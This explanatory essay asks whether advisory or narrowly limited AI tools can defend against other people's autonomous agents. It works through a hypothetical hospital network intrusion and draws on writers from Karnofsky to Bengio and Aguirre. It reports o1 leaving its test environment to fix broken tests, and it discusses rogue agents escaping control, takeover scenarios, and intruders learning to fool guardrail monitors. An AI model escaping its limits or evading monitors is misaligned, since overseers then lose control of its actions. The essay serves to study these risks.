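# Whether Bounded AI Tools Can Defend Against Autonomous Agents Built by Others

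## The question and the terms it needs

Tool AI is artificial intelligence built to advise people or act within narrow limits, rather than to pursue goals on its own. Some researchers have proposed it as the safer way to build very capable systems, from Holden Karnofsky in 2012 to the more recent plan for Scientist AI, which would only explain and predict. One objection is that even if a tool never harms the people who adopt it, others can still build autonomous agents, which choose and carry out their own sequence of actions toward a goal. Those agents may attack people who adopted only tools. Whether tools can defend against such agents is a security question, most familiar in the setting of computer networks.

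Suppose that at two in the morning an agent built by someone else logs into a hospital's network with a nurse's stolen password. It lists the machines it can reach, finds a server with an old flaw, copies an administrator's credentials from it and starts looking for the backups. The hospital also has a capable AI system, but its managers allow it only to advise. Within seconds the system recommends disabling the nurse's account and cutting the server off from the network. The recommendation goes to the phone of an administrator, who is asleep, while the intruding agent needs nobody's approval to continue. The managers restricted their system because the same server may carry laboratory results to the emergency department, and cutting it off on a false alarm could hurt patients.

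### Tools and agents

The usual definition of an AI tool goes back to Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. His passage on the subject, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with the example of Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. The driver can follow it, change a setting and ask again, or ignore it.

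In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both begin by calculating, from a data set D, which action A would maximize some parameter P. A tool then shows its user A, A's likely consequences, and other actions that score well, while an agent executes A. In the hospital example, D would be the network's logs, P something like the harm avoided, and A the order to cut off the server. Karnofsky argued that in most existing software the calculation is separable from the execution, so programmers can leave the execution out. He also saw no reason to expect deception from such a program, since it isn't instructed to bring about a high value of P.

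Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, disagreed in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that a planner good enough to beat people needs a model of the world, some grasp of what its user wants, and a way of searching through far more plans than it could check one by one. Those are the hard parts to get right, and they are much the same whether the program displays its plan or executes it. Displaying a plan is not simple either. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only with a tree of billions of move sequences. A planner might propose a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, but nobody could verify unaided that the protein folds as predicted. If programmers require plans that people find understandable, the program will also optimize its explanations, and Yudkowsky expects that to go wrong in new ways. In an example he takes from a commenter, a patient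 asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program forecasts certain death. The patient despairs, which makes the forecast come true at no cost.

Yudkowsky's reply is about how hard it is to design a powerful tool. He doesn't claim that human approval is worthless, and he admits he hadn't got far in describing exactly what people gain from it. His reply matters little for the hospital's simplest defenses, because anyone can understand an order to cut off a server. It matters more for complicated defenses, such as a plan to rebuild forty servers in a particular order, which a tired administrator approves without being able to check.

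The clean break between calculating and executing also creates a problem for defenders. In an email exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), the programmer Jaan Tallinn pointed out that somebody could attach a trivial "master" program to a tool, which would keep asking for the best next action and carry out each answer. Karnofsky granted that this would probably work. If so, anybody who copies a strong tool could turn it into an agent with a few lines of code, so defenders who rely on tools must also keep them from being stolen.

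### Four levels of autonomy

Two categories are too few for security work, because the same program may act on one machine and ask first on the next. Engineers have long used graded scales, which the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels for these centers, the teams that monitor an organisation's network. The lowest level is entirely manual work. The other four closely match the scale below, which uses that paper's examples.

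| Level | What the machine may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Rank, predict and recommend | A monitoring system scores alerts by severity; analysts review the worst ones and reset passwords themselves |
| Action after human approval | Prepare a response and carry it out once a person agrees | After finding malware, the system prepares to isolate a critical server and waits for an analyst to confirm |
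| Pre-authorized action | Carry out a narrow, specified response at once, because people approved the rule beforehand | The system removes phishing emails, blocks hostile addresses and isolates compromised machines; analysts supervise and handle exceptions |
| Open-ended agency | Choose its own steps toward a goal | The system hunts for intruders across the network, contains ransomware, starts recovery and updates its own detection models |

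Commercial products already mix the levels. Around 2024, Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* described settings for its Defender security software that ran from no automated response, through several that require approval for some or all files, to full automation. Under the approval settings, if nobody responds to a proposed action within seven days, the software treats it as rejected and does not carry it out. Microsoft recommends full automation and reports that customers who used it had 40 percent more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower settings. That figure comes from the vendor, and because customers chose their own settings, some of the gap may come from differences between the customers.

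A related Microsoft feature, automatic attack disruption, is a clearer example of pre-authorized action. It contains devices and user accounts during an attack without manual approval, even, Microsoft notes, on devices set to partial automation for other fixes. An administrator can exempt a group of devices in advance, though Microsoft advises exempting only a few. The hospital could exempt the server that carries laboratory results and let the software cut off anything else. People would still make the decision about patients, but they would make it before an attack.

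People have advocated open-ended agency in defense for years. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018), written for a NATO research group, sets out a design for software agents that would take "largely autonomous" defensive actions on military networks. *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines the field by systems that "can act without human tasking".

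How much autonomy should a given task get? Mohsin and colleagues offer a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is the autonomy the machine should have, C the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the machine, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two λs are weights. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and that isolating a hospital server scores 0.4 for complexity and 0.8 for risk. With trust at 0.5, A is 0.7, which Mohsin and colleagues place at the level where the machine carries out defined tasks by itself. With trust at 0.2, A falls to 0.52, and the machine must wait for approval. These numbers are invented, and the formula is more useful for organizing one's thinking than for measurement. Its most important limitation here is that it has no separate term for the harm caused by waiting, which may be the largest factor at two in the morning.

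### The disputed level

People disagree about whether a system that takes pre-authorized actions still counts as a tool. If it does, a defender who refuses to build agents can still respond in seconds, and it matters much less if the administrator is asleep. Otherwise, a defender who relies on tools has to wait for a person every time.

Karnofsky's text leans toward counting software that isolates a laptop as a tool. He let his tool take a small, safe set of actions that people had fixed in advance, and thought they could drop particular steps of human review once those steps clearly worked as intended. But he was writing about collecting data, which is milder than cutting a machine off from a network. His two-step definition also weighs against this reading, since software that isolates a laptop has executed action A.

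A well-known textbook definition also makes the third level a kind of agency. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) recount in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. By that standard, both the containment software and a thermostat are agents. Current usage is loose as well. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues note in *The Cyber Defense Review* that people now apply the word "agents" to systems that are only partially autonomous. Yudkowsky pointed out that ordinary software routinely acts without asking, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. He meant this as evidence against Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of suggestions. It also suggests that acting without asking is a poor test of whether something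 is a dangerous agent.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, two things the argument tends to confuse. They define autonomy as how far a system works without its user's involvement, and agency as its capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends on what it has the means to do. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. A rule that isolates infected laptops is similar. It fits the definition of a bounded tool, which is an AI system that answers, predicts or acts only within limits people set in advance and pursues no open-ended goal.

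That seems the more useful classification, but it holds only while the rule stays narrow. "Isolate any laptop that the detector marks as infected" leaves the machine almost nothing to decide, while "Take whatever steps keep the intruder out" leaves it nearly everything, even though a person approved both rules beforehand. There is no sharp line between the two kinds of rule, and people tend to drift toward the wider kind out of habit. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said the usual path is to write something that answers a question, wait until it does so reliably, and then give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned through many errors how to do this safely, but still got surprises.

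### Who attacks, and what counts as enough

The agent in the hospital's network could belong to very different opponents. If a criminal gang or a state is directing it, somebody chose the target and wants something from it, so police can make arrests, governments can threaten retaliation, and a gang may move on when its attacks stop making money. Early on, in his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky worried more about a person using a very powerful tool to gain control of the world than about a program pursuing some arbitrary goal of its own.

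The agent may also have nobody directing it. A rogue agent acts outside the control of both its developer and its user. Tallinn imagined one starting by accident, when a bug connects a "master" program to a capable predictor. Threats and ransom payments may be useless against it. But it also has no sponsor, so it stops unless it can find computers to run on and a way to pay for them.

A rival's large, well-funded system is harder to deal with. It runs openly in the rival's own data centers, with staff to repair it, and removing it from one hospital leaves the rest of it intact. Tallinn expected competing groups to come under enormous pressure to cut the time their systems spend waiting for people, and to sabotage one another. Karnofsky agreed, especially about sabotage, but doubted that it mattered much, because he thought the first reckless person to switch on such a system would probably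 win. If he was right, a defense that begins when the attack begins is too late. In 2012 he therefore proposed using security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents at all. Any of these opponents may come from a reckless developer, meaning a company, state or person who deploys autonomous agents without adequate safeguards, by intent or carelessness.

The word "suffice" is similarly ambiguous. The strictest standard is that no attack ever succeeds, which defenders don't meet now, with or without AI. Mohsin and colleagues cite figures from IBM's reports on the cost of data breaches, in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach and another 73 to contain it. Applying the strictest standard would rule out tools before anyone had looked at the evidence, and it would rule out defensive agents too.

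A less strict standard is that losses stay at a level a society can bear, as they do with fire and fraud. The hospital sends ambulances elsewhere for a day, restores its records from backups and pays for the repairs. Whether that is bearable depends on how many other hospitals are in the same position at the same time, and on whether patients die. The last standard is only that no catastrophe be irreversible. In 2011, Tallinn was concerned about irreversible changes, "one-way transitions" that people can neither correct nor undo.

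The same defense can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, and that the attempts are independent. Over 1,000 attempts, it lets through one on average, and the chance that it stops them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. That would be an excellent record for protecting hospitals from ransomware, but a terrible one if a single success could release something that nobody can call back. Independence is a generous assumption, since hospitals that run the same software share its flaws.

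Whether tools can defend against agents is a separate question from whether they earn as much money. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues mainly that they won't earn as much, although he also expects military competition to penalize them. A business whose tools make it somewhat less profitable than its competitors can carry on for years. The hospital needs only to keep the agent in its network from doing serious harm, and it can use things that bring in no revenue, such as offline backups and paper charts. Even if tools won most of the market, their users would still face whatever agents a few reckless developers released. Earnings do affect defense indirectly, because if agents make much more money, more people will run them, more of them can go wrong, and a hostile owner will have more to spend on an attack.

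## The argument that tools cannot stop agents

Written out in full, the security objection to tools has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Somebody will build capable autonomous agents.
2. Some of these agents will attack other people, because their owners direct them to or because they escape control.
3. Stopping such an agent takes speed, breadth and adaptability comparable to its own.
4. People who use only tools lack that speed, breadth or adaptability.
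5. Therefore tools do not suffice for defense.

Speed here is how soon a defender responds. Breadth is how many machines and kinds of attack the defender can handle at once, and adaptability is how well it copes when the attacker does something new.

### What could test the premises

The claim that somebody will build agents is the easiest to check, and it has largely come true. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects signs from 2025 that companies were building them on purpose. That January, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" within the year, and Microsoft later made agents the theme of its developer conference. Companies now sell such agents, though how capable they will become is still uncertain. A developer who wants only a tool might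 also end up with an agent. *Tools want to become agents* argues that for many goals, the best plan a very capable tool could find is to have itself turned into an agent, because the tool is one of the most useful things its owner has. One commenter objected that Google Maps gives directions to the place requested, not to somewhere else.

Incident records can show whether agents attack people or escape. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement mentions that o1, an OpenAI model, got out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. The model exceeded its limits to finish an assigned job and harmed nobody, so the episode supports the worry about escape better than the worry about attack. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), a post written partly with AI, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin think that some rogue agents would attack before they were strong enough to win. An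 agent that expects its developer to replace it within months has little to lose from an attack that will probably fail, and it may also overrate its chances. If they are right, the first real tests will be attacks that defenders can survive. They admit that such scenarios rest on extrapolation and thought experiments, because there are no past cases to study.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is far from obvious. A locked door has no speed, yet it stops burglars. Records of intrusions can test this premise by showing whether slow but well-prepared defenders have stopped fast attackers. Competitions between autonomous programs and people with tools can test whether the people lack what they need. Pre-authorized rules already give human defenders plenty of speed and a good deal of breadth, but not enough adaptability, because the rules don't cover attacks that nobody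 foresaw.

None of this evidence covers agents far more capable than today's. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's post, argued that the usual proposed defenses could work against AI of roughly human ability, but not against systems that innovate and plan at a truly superhuman level. He expected the defenses to provide months or years of extra time.

### An agent can decline to act

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two general reasons to expect tools to fall short. One is a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can match a tool by limiting itself to communicating, and it can do better when acting would help.

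In symbols, let T be the set of policies open to a tool, where a policy is a complete rule for responding to whatever the system observes. Let A be the set of policies open to an agent. Every policy in T is also in A. If V(π) measures how well policy π does on some task, then

max V(π) over all π in A ≥ max V(π) over all π in T

because adding members to a set cannot lower its maximum. In the hospital, an agent that finds it too risky to cut off the laboratory server can message the administrator, which is all that the advisory system could have done.

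Gwern calls the proof trivial and attaches two conditions to it. The agent must have enough data to learn where its actions don't help and stop taking them there. It must also have a long enough horizon for the gains from exploration (trying actions to discover their effects) to outweigh the losses. Both conditions are hard to meet in a hospital, because serious intrusions are rare, which leaves little to learn from, and every experiment with cutting off a working server may hurt a patient. The inequality compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while the hospital has to choose between the products on sale that year. Gwern also grants that a reader could accept the proof and still think the two kinds of system are equally intelligent.

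### From doing a task to winning a contest

Even if both conditions hold, the proof compares two systems that do the same job with the same resources, whereas a defender and an attacker have different jobs. The hospital only needs its tool to be good enough against this intruder, which it can be even though an agent would have done better.

Suppose the intruder needs four minutes to get from the stolen password to the backups, and an administrator who is awake needs ten minutes to approve a response. The tool fails, while an agent that responds in two seconds succeeds. Now suppose the hospital had put its backups on a separate network that takes the intruder another fifteen minutes to enter. The administrator now has nine minutes to spare. The agent is still much faster, but its extra speed no longer changes the outcome. If the hospital also keeps a copy of its records on a disk in a locked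 cupboard, the intruder cannot destroy every copy, however fast it is. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how preparation can decide whether a tool suffices, even though the agent remains the better system throughout.

The outcome also depends on each side's resources. A rogue agent running on a few stolen accounts may be more capable than any of the hospital's tools and still lose, because the hospital's staff can unplug a machine. But a state can spend far more on breaking into one hospital than the hospital's entire budget, and a tool that could have handled a criminal gang would then fail.

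The two sides also want different things. The hospital can succeed against a gang that gives up once the attack stops being profitable, without outmaneuvering the intruder. An intruder that wants only to cause damage has an easier task than the hospital, which has to keep treating patients while it defends itself. Barten and Martin call the general difficulty a many-to-one problem, because the defender must protect many weak points while the attacker has to find only one.

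The proof also holds the rest of the world fixed while it compares policies. Real opponents react to what a defender can do, so an extra power can be a liability. If intruders know that the hospital's agent is allowed to shut down any server, they can fake signs of an infection on the laboratory server and cause the agent to shut it down. The same trick would only make an advisory system give a bad recommendation, which a person could reject. A perfect agent would detect the fake, but the hospital's agent is imperfect. A defender can even gain by giving up an option. For example, a hospital legally barred from paying ransoms is a less attractive target than one that can choose to pay.

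### Learning by acting

Gwern's other reason is that systems that choose their own actions also become better at understanding and predicting. He traces this through every stage of building an AI system. While computing an answer, a program can choose which parts of the input to focus on and how long to keep working on a hard case. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from. Other programs can choose its settings and design. A program that can act in an environment can also produce examples that no existing dataset contains.

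A detector that can choose which examples to have labeled may need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 above which network traffic is hostile, to within 0.001. With examples picked at random, it needs on the order of 1/0.001, or 1,000 labels. If it can choose, it picks the midpoint, discards the half that the label rules out, and repeats. Ten labels are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of examples needed for an error of ε drops from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε), a result Gwern takes from the literature on active learning. He presents the cut-off example as a toy problem, and real traffic doesn't divide so neatly.

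Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Its developers first trained it to predict moves in records of human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because this produced positions that never occur in those records. Programs trained only on human games can go badly wrong against strategies too poor for any expert to try, because the records contain no examples of them. Gwern also describes YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to a method that accounts for the later effects of each recommendation. The lead researcher called the change the largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

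These examples matter for security because an intruder looks for situations that the defender's data doesn't cover, and cutting off one machine changes what the intruder tries next. A detector trained only on routine traffic and old attacks may be weakest where a capable agent will probe.

But most of the choices on Gwern's list require no freedom to act in the world. A program is still a tool if it decides which part of a log file to read twice, or asks an analyst to label the ten most informative alerts. AlphaGo improved on a simulated board, where a bad move did no harm. A security company could likewise train its system against simulated intruders on a copy of the hospital's network, then install it with permission only to advise or to carry out a few approved responses. The product would fit the definition of a bounded tool, even though it was trained with agent-like methods. The argument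 from learning is therefore much stronger against a tool trained only on past records than against one trained in a good simulator.

A simulator leaves out details of the real hospital, such as forgotten machines and staff who share passwords, and an agent that could experiment on the live network would discover them sooner. An attacker that changes its methods every week would also make last month's training out of date. How much a defender loses by limiting its system after training depends on how fast attacks change, and neither the proof nor the example of Go settles the question. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build, can take much more computation to train, and use some of their data to learn how to choose, but he expects their advantage to grow with better hardware and larger datasets.

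### Defensive agents may fail too

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, doubts that defending with agents instead of tools would be enough. His essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. According to an AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography, he holds that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from badly behaved ones. The abstract lists four reasons: attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs, the defenders may lack resources, and some dangers can be dealt with only by preventing the bad AGIs from existing.

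Trust matters a great deal when comparing agents with tools. If the hospital's managers buy a powerful defensive agent but don't trust it, they will require it to ask before it acts, so it will work as a tool, with a tool's delays. Their distrust may be quite reasonable, since an agent strong enough to beat a hostile one could do a great deal of damage if its makers had got something wrong.

Barten and Martin describe how the law also limits defenders. A hostile agent can spread to any server it can break into and pay helpers with stolen money. A defensive AI that does what its owners want faces the same limits they do. A security company's AI can protect the client's machines but can legally do little outside them. A police AI would have wider powers, but only within its own territory and only once somebody had broken a law. An army or a secret service could reach further, at the risk of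 starting a war. New laws could loosen these limits, but Barten and Martin warn that this might itself endanger people or make their lives worse.

Staying within the law also gives defenders advantages, since they can raise money openly, hire staff, speak to the public with some credibility and ask the authorities for help. Barten and Martin do not claim to know which side has the overall advantage. They favor several imperfect layers of defense, so that one layer stops what another misses, but they note that this fails if victory in a single domain is enough for a takeover. For instance, an agent that gained control of a weapon of mass destruction would not need to defeat the hospital's network security. They conclude that a world with many AI systems might face an existential threat even if developers had solved the technical problem of making AI do what its owners intend.

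Byrnes is more pessimistic. According to the abstract of his essay, he does not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination, or a more resilient society to solve the problem, and he sees only three feasible solutions, all of them extreme. People could use force to prevent anyone from creating AGI. They could rely on AGIs that are friendly but not corrigible, which would protect people but would not let people correct them or shut them down. Or, after a catastrophe caused by AGI, they could build a massive defense system against all AGIs. He thinks these measures are unlikely because safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people hesitate to use AGIs aggressively, and an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous.

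Byrnes's essay is therefore a poor argument for replacing tools with agents. Most people would accept only defensive agents that they can correct and switch off, and Byrnes expects those agents to fall short. His first measure, a ban, does not require a defensive agent at all, and it goes further than Karnofsky's 2012 proposal to use security measures against anyone launching an unsafe agent. It is unclear whether people with tools could enforce such a ban, but they would need to find projects before they are finished, which is a different task from chasing a finished agent through a network.

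### Copying the attacker's strategy

One optimistic argument starts from a result in game theory. In a two-player game where both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If they did, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof relies, like Gwern's argument, on the idea that a spare option does no harm. It doesn't work for chess, where having to move sometimes leaves a player worse off.

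In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano borrowed the name for a looser claim about AI. For any strategy that an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, could use to gain influence over the future, a group of people with similar AI and resources could use an equivalent one. If that holds, and people and their AI systems start with 99 percent of the world's resources, they should end with about 99 percent of the influence. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a person who wants the greatest happiness competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The person can gather resources in exactly the same way as the machine, and the two need to differ only in what they finally do with them.

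For the hospital, copying would mean that if intruders use AI to search its software for flaws, its defenders use equally good AI to search first. The defenders would then benefit from their greater resources, since hospitals, software companies and governments together can afford far more computing power than one rogue agent. The assumption is less reassuring about any single night, because people might keep nearly all their influence over the long run and still lose several hospitals along the way.

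The mathematics only loosely supports Christiano's assumption. He drew on Jessica Taylor's results about coalitions in games with many players, which cover narrow types of game. He also listed eleven ways the assumption might fail. Several affect every defender, and one especially disadvantages people who use tools.

The assumption that defenders have "similar AI" can fail when people make their AI safe by making it weaker, for example by having it act cautiously or wait for approval. A tool is by definition a system limited in this way, so its users do not meet the assumption. Carlsmith separates the work that people want done from the values that direct it, as when parents hire a guard to protect their children. He expects human labor to become wildly uncompetitive with AI, but thinks that human values might still compete if AI did the labor for people. People who insist on approving each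 step still do part of the labor themselves. Pre-authorized rules let the tool do some of that part, but only against attacks that people foresaw when they wrote the rules.

An unaligned AI would have two other advantages even if the defenders had an agent of their own. First, human bodies are vulnerable. The AI could start a pandemic or a war, or ruin harvests, and people couldn't usefully respond in kind because it doesn't eat or breathe. Second, it may be willing to use wasteful strategies that defenders would reject. Carlsmith's example is a "locust", a system that wants only to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would refuse to. Similarly, an intruder can crash a hundred machines to learn which attack works, but the hospital can't test its defenses on live equipment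 that way.

Christiano also thought unaligned systems could gain a one-time advantage because people may care less than an AI does about the distant future. This matters little once an intrusion is under way, though it may explain why a hospital never paid for a separate backup network. In the discussion under his essay, he added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, a failure his list had left out. A hospital that uses only bounded tools is less exposed to that mistake than one looking to buy a powerful agent.

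In the same discussion, Wei Dai raised an objection to relying on tools that is harder to answer. Copying a strategy requires understanding it, and people may not be able to understand a complex or subtle one. The plan for rebuilding forty servers is one such strategy. Christiano answered that AI systems could help people judge proposals without following every step of the reasoning themselves. In a hospital under attack, those systems would have to find the planner's mistakes before the intruder reached the backups.

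## How advocates of non-agentic AI would defend with it

Advocates of non-agentic AI generally accept that other people will build agents, and three of them have made proposals relevant to defending against those agents. Yoshua Bengio would have a trustworthy predictor check an agent's actions before the agent takes them. Anthony Aguirre would stop anyone from building the most dangerous agents. Eric Drexler would have institutions combine many limited AI systems, some of which could work on defense.

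### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Scientist AI, which has two parts. The world model generates theories that could explain the data and weighs them by Bayes' rule. A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and less if it takes longer to describe. Ten extra bits of description divide its prior probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The inference machine is a neural network that answers questions by averaging over the theories.

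Suppose the world model gives a probability of 0.7 to the theory that the nurse is working late and 0.3 to the theory that someone stole her password. The hospital asks whether her account will touch the backups within ten minutes. The probability is 0.01 if she is working late and 0.7 if someone stole her password. The overall probability is therefore 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.7, or about 22 percent. If the system is calibrated, about 22 percent of the events to which it gives that probability happen.

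Training would also teach the system to separate claims from facts. Most documents enter the training data as records of what somebody said, and the system has to estimate separately whether it is true. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio gave the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. The best explanation of their words is that they hold a false belief, however many people say it. Separating claims from facts would also help the system defend a hospital's network, because intruders forge log entries and impersonate other people in messages.

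Bengio and his colleagues want to use this system as a guardrail around AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail considers the plausible readings of its safety rules, estimates the probability that the action breaks at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, refine the rule by comparing the action with doing nothing. In simplified notation, let p be the predicted probability of harm if the system acts, and q the probability if it abstains. The guardrail blocks the action when

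ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) > α

where α is a threshold that people choose.

If the hospital had an agent of its own, the agent might propose cutting off the laboratory server. To use invented numbers, the chance of harming a patient on a quiet night might be 2 percent if it does so and 0.1 percent if it doesn't. The left side of the formula is then about 3, so with α set at 1 the guardrail blocks the action. During an intrusion, leaving the server connected might carry a 30 percent chance of harm. The left side then falls to about −3, and the agent may proceed. The rule counts the harm caused by waiting, unlike Mohsin and colleagues' formula for choosing a level of autonomy.

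The system would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and the guardrail would become stricter when that estimate is low. This is sensible for an agent that writes software or runs experiments, because the developers can usually wait. It is more awkward in defense, because the predictor's answers would be least reliable during a new kind of attack, and the guardrail might hold back the hospital's agent when the hospital most needed it. The managers would have to decide in advance what to do in that case, such as apply a simple containment rule and wake the administrator.

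Scientist AI is still mostly a design. The main theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training accidentally produces a predictor that misleads its users in order to cause harm. The bound is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score equally well in training, and C is how much the training process could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small but do not measure them. They also leave out misuse, adversarial queries and the safety of any agent built on top of the predictor. The theorem gives the hospital a reason to trust its own tool, but it does not address what a stranger's agent will do.

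### Guardrails and other people's agents

A guardrail stops an agent only if somebody has installed it to check that agent's actions. Bengio acknowledges that a gang using an agent to attack a hospital has no reason to install one. Fortune (2026) reports his warning that users can strip the guardrails out of openly released models. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said it is impossible to keep bad actors from using such models, since they can delete the safety code or retrain the model. He told 80,000 Hours that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, so technical safety is not sufficient without international agreements.

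Bengio and colleagues also address the gap briefly near the end of their 2025 paper. They write that a safe superintelligent agent "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system", because treaties and regulations can reduce the risk but not remove it. They don't know whether anyone can build such an agent safely. They would use Scientist AI to help find out, since an untrustworthy AI researcher might hide back doors in the design. They treat Scientist AI, the best-known plan for non-agentic AI, as a safer way to reach the point where people could decide whether to build a defensive agent, and they do not claim that it will always be enough for defense.

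The hospital could instead use the guardrail against the intruder. Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* describes a monitor that rejects dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted agents. A request from the gang's agent is one of that agent's outputs, so a monitor at the hospital could check every request it receives, whoever sent it.

That would make it a very good intrusion detector, but the intruder might learn to fool it or find a way around it, for instance through the old flaw in the server. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks always make some mistakes, and he called the completely adversarial case "hopeless". Someone who trains an agent to anticipate a guardrail, perhaps using records of what the guardrail rejected before, may find actions that it wrongly approves. Bengio proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that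 the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's weak spots, but this works only for an agent that the defender trains.

Joint training belongs to the next stage of his research, in which he would turn the predictor into an agent. The agent would choose actions by estimating how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He expects it to need about as much computing power as the leading models. Wiblin, who interviewed him, writes in his summary that LawZero has raised about $35 million and that a full-scale version would cost billions. A reckless developer could deploy an agent before LawZero raises the rest.

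One commenter on the summary doubted that a predictor could compete with an agent even if it knew as much. The commenter imagined two armies with superintelligent AI, one whose system answers questions about where to aim and another whose system has a gun and starts shooting. This is a strong objection to using AI only for advice, but a weaker one to tools that can take actions people have authorized in advance. An army could, for example, let such a tool fire at incoming missiles as soon as it recognized them.

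Another commenter thought Scientist AI would be more promising if a global ban on superintelligence came first. Without one, the commenter expected a few people to ask the predictor whether their plans were safe and many others to ask it how to build a superintelligence. Bengio also wants countries to agree on limits, so the disagreement is mostly about what has to happen first.

### Aguirre's ban on full combinations

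Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to keep the strongest hostile agents from existing. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) separates three properties of AI systems. Autonomy is how far a system acts without supervision, generality is the range of things it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent but narrow and passive. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot may discuss almost anything but do nothing until somebody asks. Aguirre would allow systems like these, with safety rules that depend on their strength. He would forbid systems that fully combine all three properties, which he calls AGI.

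Aguirre's proposal leaves defenders more room than Karnofsky's definition of a tool does. The hospital could run a program that contains intrusions in seconds, and better than any person, as long as the program could do little else. But a program that analyzes only network traffic would miss some attacks, such as an intruder telephoning the night staff and imitating the director's voice. Adding more skills to the program would move it toward the combination that Aguirre wants to ban.

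A common objection is that a country that gives up AGI will be at the mercy of one that doesn't. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre replies that a race to AGI can end in only four ways: the racers stop, by agreement or because somebody forces them to; one wins and stops the others; they destroy one another's ability to continue; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time.

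He doubts that even winning the race to AGI would make a country secure. Others would soon have AGI too, so the winner would have to shut down their projects. Rival governments, some of them with nuclear weapons, would see this coming and have strong reasons to steal or destroy the leading project first, perhaps by sabotaging its training runs or attacking the factories that make its chips. Racing also leaves little time to learn how to control the system. If its builders lose control, it threatens them along with everyone else. On this view, a country would be safer if it did not pursue AGI.

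The argument is persuasive if every country races or every country stops, but less so if one country stops while its rival continues. If the rival cannot control its AGI, a second uncontrolled AGI would hardly help, so the country that stopped has lost little. But if the rival keeps control, it has an obedient and very general system, while the other country has only narrow tools. Aguirre gives no reason to think the tools would win. He expects generals to defer to AI, or to put it in charge, because they fear giving the enemy a decisive advantage. This is very close to the objection that tools are too slow.

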